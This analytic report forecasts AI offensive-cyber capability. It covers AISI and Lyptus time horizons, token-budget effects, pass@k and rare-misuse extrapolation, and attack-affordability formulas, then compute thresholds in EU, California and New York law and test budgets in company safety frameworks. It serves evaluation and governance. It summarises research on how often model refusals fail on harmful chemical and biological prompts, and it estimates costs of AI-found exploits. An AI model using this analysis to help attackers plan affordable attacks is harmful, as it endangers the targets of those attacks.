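AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases the February estimate on an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare old models with new ones. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn to check that no single one was driving the result.

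In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. The narrow range from AISI's check did not indicate that this might happen, because it measures how much the line depends on each past model, not how far the next model might be from the line. AISI describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction".

AISI's test had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. When a model almost never fails, you can't tell from the data the task length at which its success rate would start to fall, so AISI could say that the trend had been too slow but not by how much.

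Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed three-hour tasks half the time with 2 million tokens. These are the main estimates at small budgets:

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
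|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

Peters' doubling time has held up well, but his starting point has not. Starting at six minutes in June 2025 and doubling every five months gives a task horizon of about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but Lyptus measured ten times that. The two studies used different tasks and human baselines, which may explain some of the gap, but the amount of work each model could do probably matters too. In a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters named single-shot evaluation as a clear limitation of the original study.

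### What larger budgets corrected

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's time horizon estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. If the doubling time at the smaller limit was still 4.7 months, it was about 2.9 months at the larger one.

These differences have a large effect on forecasts. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will complete a 40-hour hacking task 80% of the time:

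| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon now | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Doublings needed | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Wait | 20 months | 4.5 months |

Most of the 16-month difference comes from the higher starting point. With a 14-hour horizon, the wait would be only seven months even with the slower doubling time. For a forecast this short, one expensive test of a current model helps more than a better estimate of the trend.

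Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, according to AISI. If the best models' horizon is seven times longer at 50 million tokens today, these two trends imply that it was about 2.4 times longer a year ago. A forecaster who measured the effect in 2025 and applied the same correction to 2026 models would have estimated their horizons at about a third of the right length. Testers therefore have to repeat the expensive measurement with each generation.

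Lyptus's results suggest a similar budget effect. According to the web page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens, raised its 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is a 3.4-fold gain for five times the tokens. If the horizon follows a power law in the budget, the exponent is

ln(3.4) / ln(5) ≈ 0.76

AISI's sevenfold gain from 20 times the tokens gives an exponent of 0.65. Lyptus's exponent, applied to AISI's 2-hour figure, would have predicted about 19 hours at 50 million tokens. AISI's figure was 14 hours, so the forecast would have been fairly good for a twentyfold increase. Lyptus's exponent may be too high because Lyptus reran only the failed tasks, and some of them would have succeeded on a second try without a larger budget.

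The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May, when the longest in its set took 12 hours. The 2-hour figure is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks at the same budget. AISI may have read it from a line fitted to several models' results, or the best models may fail on some shorter tasks.

AISI also fitted the steeper trend after the April models came out, so the trend describes the past year better but did not predict it. The closest thing to a successful forecast is AISI's warning in March that horizon estimates from small token budgets would be too conservative. Later measurements at 50 million tokens confirmed this.

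### What the curves missed

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend at the same 2.5-million-token limit used to fit it, so the limit can't explain why they did better than forecast. Full curves for the older models would have shown that those models could do more with more tokens, but a forecaster would still have had to guess how much better the next models would be.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, allows a rough test of how much the curves would have helped with forecasting. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had tested seven models on it, released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by up to 59%, and the curves did not level off.

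Suppose a forecaster had used these results to predict how many steps the best model of April 2026 would average with 100 million tokens. Extending the scores at 10 million tokens by two months gives 11 steps on a linear trend or 12 on an exponential one. Using the curves as well adds 59%, which raises the forecast to 17 to 19 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so the curves would have removed more than half of the error.

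The curves would have been much less help in predicting whether a model would finish the attack, which matters more for risk. The best single run before Mythos Preview had reached step 22. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million had added about six steps to Opus 4.6's average, which was still 16 steps short of the end. At six more steps for each tenfold increase, finishing would have taken around 50 billion tokens. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts with 100 million. AISI later ranked the gains from the two April models among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

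The same thing happened with Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but both Astra models then succeeded much sooner than AISI expected, even though AISI probably had more capability curves for hacking than any other public body.

### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Sweeps up to 50 or 100 million tokens are expensive to repeat for every new model. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open question and is developing methods to do it. The published methods mostly predict how many tasks a model will solve given many separate attempts, which is an easier problem.

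Forecasters usually fit a power law to coverage (pass@k) at small numbers of attempts and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful prompts. It made forecasts from a small sample of the 10,000 recorded attempts for each and checked them against the rest. The power law often predicted success on more than 100% of tasks. The older method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which estimates how difficulty varies across tasks, gave forecasts that were consistently too low at large numbers of attempts.

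Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each task has its own fixed chance of success, p, but they describe the spread of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose its two parameters, α and β, to make the observed counts of successes as likely as possible. The forecast is then

coverage at k attempts = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. They also spend more attempts on tasks that the model has rarely or never solved, because those determine the curve at large k.

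For some models, the new method cut the mean squared error to less than a tenth of that of older methods. In one artificial test with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, its typical error at 1,000 attempts was about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the older estimate of task difficulty. That test favored the new method because the values of p came from a uniform distribution, a special case of the beta distribution that the method assumes. On real tasks, nobody knows the right family of curves in advance.

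Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if a tester makes n attempts at each task and looks only at how many tasks had each number of successes, the results generally can't determine coverage beyond n attempts, even if the tester adds more tasks. For example, two sets of tasks can give identical results at 16 attempts and very different ones at 1,000.

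They then used the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published to calculate how wide the uncertainty would be. The table gives the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, with the range of values that smaller samples would allow:

| Tasks and model | Actual | From 16 attempts | From 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
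| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Competition programming, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The range in the second row spans a factor of more than 2,600, but expressed as coverage, it runs from 92% to almost 100%, which many forecasters could accept. Quadrupling the attempts per task nearly eliminated the uncertainty. But these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, and a real test with about a hundred tasks would produce wider ranges.

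Singh and Singh also tested the beta method on the same data, with 64 attempts per task. For competition mathematics, it overestimated the share of unsolved tasks by 33% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger. For school mathematics, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, which was too low by a factor of more than 85, even after allowing for noise in the data. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000, while it solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. The smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for this hard one. A forecaster worried about one very difficult attack could make a similar error.

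### Rare failures and trained budgets

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed a related question, which was whether a few hundred prompts could predict the worst response among tens of thousands. In their main tests, they generated prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated the probability p that each would get a particular harmful output. They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), because extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

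highest ψ among n prompts ≈ c + d·ln(n)

They fitted c and d to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extended the line. With 900 prompts, 86% of their misuse forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical model. If the 72% and the 50-fold average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. The probabilities were tiny, so even these errors averaged less than two percentage points.

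Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model. This is an improvement for safety, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model too early. But the method measures how often a model's refusals fail, not how capable the model is. It also assumes that later prompts resemble earlier ones, which would not hold for attackers who learn from refusals. Kazdan and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, because it assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones.

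Long agent runs are even less like independent attempts, because the agent builds on its earlier work. In the programming contests that Liu and colleagues studied, agents' gains slowed at larger budgets, so a straight line through the early results would overestimate the later ones. AISI saw no such slowdown on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, so a correction based on programming contests could make a hacking forecast worse.

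Training can also change the shape of a model's capability curve. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied open-weight models trained to solve mathematics problems within a fixed token limit. The training raised accuracy near that limit and lowered it at much larger budgets. A model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens scored 9.1 percentage points below the original model on GPQA, a science test, when both had a budget of 64,000 tokens. Forcing the trained model to use more tokens didn't restore the lost accuracy.

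The original model looked much worse at small budgets partly because it often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Making it stop and answer within 4,000 tokens raised its science score by 56.2 points. A tester who saw only the small-budget scores could have misjudged which model was more capable at large budgets.

Forecasting a run's cost is a different problem from forecasting whether it will succeed. *TokenCast* (2026) presents a method that predicts an agent's token use while the agent is working, with errors 14.5% smaller on average than those of the best alternative. In a replay of recorded runs, the method completed as many as a fixed budget did while using 21.3% fewer tokens. It could make large sweeps cheaper, but it doesn't predict their results.

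### When an attack becomes affordable

A forecaster who knows what an attack costs today can combine that with a price trend to estimate when a poorer attacker could pay for it. Suppose a success costs C, the attacker's budget is B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the affordability date:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

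Take the search of the OpenBSD operating system, which found a serious flaw for about $20,000, and an attacker with $200. The cost has to fall a hundredfold. The second column below gives the wait at four rates from the price studies. The third assumes that a new model first makes each success 18 times cheaper, roughly the drop estimated earlier for Firefox exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview:

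| Yearly fall in cost | Wait from $20,000 | Wait after an 18-fold drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.73 log points (2.1-fold) | 6.3 years | 2.3 years |

When a study reports the decline in log points, that number is already ln(r). With Zhu's revised figure of 0.51, the first wait would be nine years.

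The starting cost is also uncertain. The range given earlier for the OpenBSD search was $3,600 to $800,000. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the wait would be 1.1 to 3.2 years, so even a perfect price forecast would leave about two years of uncertainty.

A large enough jump in capability removes the wait for prices to fall. If a new model found the OpenBSD flaw in one run out of ten instead of one in a thousand, at the same $20 per run, the average cost of a success would drop from $20,000 to $200. A price trend leaves out the gains in reach and reliability that McFadyen and colleagues measured.

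For Zero Energy, the formula couldn't give a date until a model had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so there was no finite C. GPT-6 Astra did, and its median success cost $429. For an attacker with $200, the four rates in the table imply further waits of 5.7, 3.6, 2.3 and 12.5 months, in the table's order. GPT-6.2 Astra lowered the median to $168 roughly two months later. The 50-fold rate came closest, but a single pair of models from one company is weak evidence for using that rate elsewhere.

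A simple extension allows for jumps. Suppose that models able to do the attack within the attacker's budget arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and that prices would otherwise make it affordable after t years. The expected wait is

(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

If such a jump comes once every two years on average, λ is 0.5, and the four waits of 1.2 to 6.3 years shrink to between 0.9 and 1.9 years. The two-year interval is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of how often such jumps come for attacks. But once jumps are at all common, their frequency matters more than the exact price trend.

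### Curves among the other forecasting evidence

Capability curves are one of several tools for forecasting AI risk, and there is little public evidence on most of these tools. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) audited the evidence on 62 selected models. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. With both measurements available for so few models, a forecaster can't say much about how training compute relates to the length of task a model can complete.

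METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the audit's quantitative results (73%). These figures may well be sound, but they share the same tasks and methods, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. AISI's hacking horizons are useful partly because they come from a separate programme. AISI calculates that METR's software results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months.

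Costa also found that changing the test can change the trend. For seven models measured on two versions of METR's test, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a five-month doubling time would become just over four months without any change in the models. This steepening of about 20% is smaller than the 60% that AISI found with a larger budget, but the two effects could easily combine if a tester changed the test and the budget together.

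The audit identifies 16 complementary kinds of measurement, including curves over inference budgets, reliability on long tasks, and results from real workplaces. Costa concludes that none can replace the others. A capability curve can't show whether attackers are using the model or whether a company's defences would stop it, and those questions need evidence from outside the laboratory.

Costa's list also includes backtesting, in which a forecaster uses only data from before a certain date to predict what came next, then scores the predictions with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Costa reports no backtest comparing capability curves with single scores, and none appears in AISI's published work on hacking horizons or in the studies by Kazdan and colleagues, Jones and colleagues, and Singh and Singh. One may exist elsewhere. Kazdan and colleagues and Jones and colleagues did score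 their forecasts, but they were predicting how existing models would behave over more attempts or more prompts. AISI's March warning came before the April models, but nobody can score it because it gave no probability or date.

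## Training-compute thresholds in law when capability can be bought at test time

Legislators need a rule that companies can apply in advance, whereas forecasters can redraw a capability curve whenever models or prices change. The main laws on advanced AI set thresholds in training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts and which stays the same however people later use the model. But if users can raise a smaller model's score by spending more at test time, a model below the threshold may perform as well as one above it.

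### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper with the same title, note that the Act can identify such models in other ways, but that the compute threshold is the most concrete.

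The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts as training compute. As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including some inference. If a developer uses a model to generate training data and keeps the data private, the compute used to generate it counts, even for discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 such samples and trains on the best 10 therefore has to count the compute for all 100. Compute used to answer users doesn't count, even if the model writes the same text it would write for training.

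Developers can leave out from a model's total the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, reward models and publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out the training of a parent model, whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (a process called distillation). Suppose a parent with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training data. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold. If the parent generated ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, it would take 20%. Training the parent could have taken 10^26 FLOP, none of which counts toward the new model's total.

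The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Legislators amended the Act this year, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

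California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so the compute used to generate those attempts presumably counts. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data and doesn't cover compute spent on users' requests.

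New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it also defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, so inference after release doesn't count. The law originally identified large developers by the cost of their compute, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment changed the test to annual revenue above $500 million, the same as California's.

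Ansari concluded that existing compute thresholds ignore inference altogether. This is true of inference after release, but the EU does count inference used to generate private synthetic data for training.

### Ord's two arguments

Toby Ord argued against training-compute thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), writing that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". He suggested a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude of extra inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

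He didn't expect anyone to spend that much on every request. Someone could use 100,000 times the usual inference compute for a few important tasks and run everything else normally. An attacker with one valuable target could do the same.

Ord softened his conclusion in the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), writing that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them. He kept the example of the 10^24 model but added that heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. In both versions, he acknowledged that current methods reach plateaus that more inference can't overcome.

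The softer claim is better supported, but it is about the most capable systems. A law on misuse also has to cover models that are merely good enough for a particular attack. In February, Ord argued that stolen and open-weight models would become less dangerous, because whoever ran them would still face high inference costs. In the October version, he added that this might not hold for someone who needs only a few good results, such as information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons.

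Ord's second argument is about inference used during training. A company can use a lot of compute at test time to get better answers from a model, train a new model to give equally good answers without the extra compute, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It started from random play and after 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. If the same method worked for language models, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Ord expected such a model to pass the EU threshold, but argued that oversight would begin only when the company put it on the EU market.

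The European Commission's guidelines complicate both parts of that prediction. Earlier training compute counts toward the total if each round continues training the same weights, but not if each round trains a new model from scratch on its parent's outputs. A company could in principle go through many rounds of the second kind and end up with a very capable model below the threshold. On timing, the Commission asks companies to notify it about models they are still training for the EU market, so it may learn of some before release. Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to deal with. Ansari cites a legal analysis that the Act covers most internal deployment, but considers the practical duties undeveloped.

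It isn't clear whether companies are doing this on a large scale. In October 2025, Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the full cycle work for language models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether any had, but found that conditions had become more favourable. Models had been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes it cheaper to generate training data with them.

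### How much inference makes up for less training

Ruiloba Portilla also tested Ord's first argument, using published results from Artificial Analysis and training-compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI. For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla grouped test runs by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

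This supports keeping the thresholds, but it doesn't rule out smaller models catching up with larger ones by using more tokens. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached it with 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, comes from this comparison. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The 1.4 may be a slip, since 14.4 is 1.44 times ten. Both 1.4 and 1.16 orders of magnitude are consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb.

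Tokens also overstate the extra compute, because a smaller model uses less compute for each one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that if developers choose model sizes to make the best use of training compute, the compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. A model with ten times the training compute would then use about 3.2 times as much per token. The table assumes that each of the benchmark's 198 questions was asked once:

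| To score 70% on GPQA Diamond | Trained at 10^24 | Trained at 10^25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the whole test | 1.6 million | 111,300 | 14.4 |
| Tokens per question | 8,100 | 560 | 14.4 |
| Relative compute per token | 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Relative inference compute | 14.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

On these assumptions, a user can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using 4.5 times the inference compute. At $10 per million tokens for both models, a question would cost about 8 cents on the smaller model and about half a cent on the larger one.

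The exchange rate is uncertain, partly because the data are observational. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, with better data and training methods, so some of their advantage probably comes from being newer. In that case, a smaller model of the same age would need less extra inference to catch up. The data also compare different models rather than the same model at different budgets. At 560 tokens a question, the larger models must have answered almost directly, while the smaller ones reasoned at length. The smaller models could do this partly because of additional training, so tokens alone don't explain how they caught up.

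Averaging the ten best runs also distorts the comparison. If one group has 100 runs and another has 12, the first average covers only the top tenth and the second covers nearly every run. Many of the training-compute figures are estimates, and a model that has seen a public benchmark's questions will score as if it had been trained with more compute than it was. These errors can make the exchange rate too high or too low.

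OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, which makes them a cleaner comparison. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, its score also rose 5.15 times as fast with extra tokens, so giving both models more tokens would widen the gap. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained faster. The larger model's advantage in rate of improvement was generally greater on harder benchmarks, which is some reassurance for regulators, though two models from one company can't establish a general rule.

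None of these tests is much like a long cyberattack. The smaller models used about 8,100 tokens per GPQA question, while AISI allows up to 50 million per hacking task and still found scores rising. The plateaus Ruiloba Portilla found were on benchmarks that mostly require a single answer. The analysis also left out repeated attempts, which help most when an attacker can check the result. The GPQA exchange rate is therefore only a rough guide for hacking, where extra inference might replace considerably more training.

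### Changing the threshold

The simplest response would be to lower the threshold. If a modest amount of inference can replace 90% of the training compute, the EU could move its threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla describes a much stricter international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

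In Europe, however, the threshold may soon cover more models than regulators can examine closely. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would now presumably mean raising it. A higher threshold would let regulators concentrate on the leading models, but it would also exempt more models that a determined user could bring to the same level with extra inference.

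Pistillo and Villalobos propose a combined measure instead, which adds the training compute that extra inference is worth to the compute actually used in training. With Ord's rule of thumb, this would be

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + r · log₁₀(k)

where k is the amount of inference compared with normal use, and r is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of inference replaces. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches an effective 10^25 when k = 10^(1/r). Ord gave a range of 0.5 to 1 for r, so the model would cross the EU line somewhere between 10 and 100 times normal use. Regulators would have to choose a value of r, even though it differs from task to task.

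They would also have to define normal use, and the proposal's example shows how difficult this is. Pistillo and Villalobos take 10^11 FLOP per request as the baseline for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. They raise it to 10^15, which they count as an increase of three orders of magnitude although it is four, and treat this as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute. But such a model uses roughly 10^11 FLOP to produce one token. An ordinary reply of 500 tokens would be 2.7 orders of magnitude above the baseline, so by their conversion almost every request would take the model past the EU threshold. A workable version would need a baseline closer to the compute used for an ordinary answer.

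Even with a better baseline, the same model could fall below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord objected in February that thresholds are supposed to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a combined measure would regulate how people use them. Companies that host models could at least supply usage data, since Ansari found that all four large providers examined report token counts for each request. But a user could divide the work among several accounts, and nobody reports the tokens used by an open-weight model on private hardware. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP, which would make monitoring difficult.

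Ord's alternative still bases the rule on the model. A law could cover every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus those above 10^24 that were trained to use large inference budgets. Regulators would not have to monitor customers, but they would need to decide which kinds of training qualified. Almost all leading models now have such training, so in practice the rule might work much like a plain threshold of 10^24.

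### Testing capabilities or regulating companies

Regulators could also test models directly and impose duties on those that show dangerous abilities. Ord favours testing with large inference budgets, and notes that the EU can already designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, while California would have to change its law. A capability test measures what regulators want to know more directly than a FLOP count does. But its result depends on the token budget, so a law that set a passing score without specifying a budget would leave a large loophole. Testing also comes late, because a model must be at least partly trained first, and regulators still need a way to choose which models to test.

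*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another proposal from the EU's Joint Research Centre, would take account of how widely people use a model. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as biased answers. But it would do little about misuse by a small group, who might be among the few users of an obscure model.

California and New York add a revenue threshold, which is easy to check and doesn't depend on how a company divides its compute between training and inference. Ord thinks that regulating companies as well as models could help with hidden progress, because the law could require companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do. But if a company below the revenue threshold releases a capable open-weight model, anyone with enough money for inference can use it. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that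 models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

A threshold on a company's total compute spending could count both training and the inference used to generate training data. It would cover companies that invest heavily but have little revenue, which the current size test misses. New York, by contrast, has just replaced its compute-cost test with a revenue test. Neither a spending threshold nor a revenue threshold would cover a customer who buys a large amount of inference from someone else.

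### Training compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it against records of chip use, and large training runs cost enough that a compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and no other measure they considered did as well on these practical points, though they accept that test-time reasoning and synthetic data have weakened the link between training compute and capability.

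The filter works best for the first of the two dates a risk forecaster might want, the earliest date on which any model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A new capability will most likely appear first in a heavily trained model with a large inference budget, and regulators can use training compute to identify early which models those could be. If they then test those models at large inference budgets, they don't need to know how much inference compute can substitute for training compute.

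Training compute is much less useful for the second date, when a particular attacker can afford the capability, because the cheapest suitable model may by then be well below the threshold. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, a capability that first needed 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^24 after 1.3 to 3.3 years, even without extra inference. If the GPQA result carried over to the attack, an attacker who used 14 times as many tokens might not have to wait at all. To find such models, regulators would also have to test some below the threshold, starting with open-weight models that do well with a large token budget.

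## Test budgets in company safety frameworks and government evaluations

Under their safety frameworks, leading AI companies test each new model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that OpenAI's own safety framework doesn't depend on the training-compute thresholds in law. But a company that tests abilities has to decide how much to spend running the model during the test. If scores rise with spending, the same model can be below a threshold at $10 per task and above it at $10,000, so the company can't say whether the model has a dangerous capability without specifying a budget.

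### Noam Brown's proposal

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI who helped develop test-time scaling, said in a No Priors podcast interview, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), that companies' existing safety policies mostly don't address what budget to test models with, though some are better than others. He explained that companies developed many of their frameworks around the time of ChatGPT, when the budget hardly mattered because GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Today's models can do far more with the larger sum. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed plotting models' performance against compute and updating safety frameworks to allow for realistic high-compute use.

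Brown wants every benchmark result to state its test budget or be plotted against tokens, cost or time. GPT-5.5's published scores were only a few points above GPT-5.4's on some benchmarks, but GPT-5.4 had used much more thinking time, and Brown said the gap was substantial when thinking time was equal. He said other researchers agreed with him about the axis but kept publishing tables of single scores because everyone else did. OpenAI, his employer, was still doing this two months later, when its launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave each model one score per benchmark, the maximum at any effort setting.

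Safety tests also take time. According to Brown, the only way to be sure what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. OpenAI releases a model every two or three months, so a month-long test would take a third to a half of the time between releases, and a six-month test would end after two or three newer models had come out. Competition discourages companies from delaying a release to finish testing. Brown suggested testing up to some budget and projecting the capability curve beyond it, but said researchers had done little work on such projections.

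Brown gives a mathematical example of what a normal test can miss. An internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Others then got GPT-5.5, which was already public, to produce the disproof by having it list strategies and steering it towards a promising one. Brown guessed that an automatic version of this search would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. The people steering GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, so the example doesn't prove that anyone would have found it without that knowledge. Still, the public model could evidently do more than its users had noticed.

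Brown didn't say which budget a safety test should use. He also declined to say whether companies should release models without knowing their limits.

### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. A model is Critical in hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

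- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

These conditions limit how much help the model gets and set how strong the targets must be. They don't specify how long the model may work, how many times it may try or how much it may spend.

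OpenAI considers cost when it chooses which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm was not already possible with existing tools at that scale, by that kind of attacker, "or for that cost". Some of the thresholds also specify an attacker or a time. The High level in biology and chemistry concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, and one test for Critical self-improvement is whether the model makes a generation of progress happen five times faster than in 2024. OpenAI could easily add a spending limit to these thresholds. It says it aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before release, but no test with a finite budget can do that while capability is still rising with inference spending.

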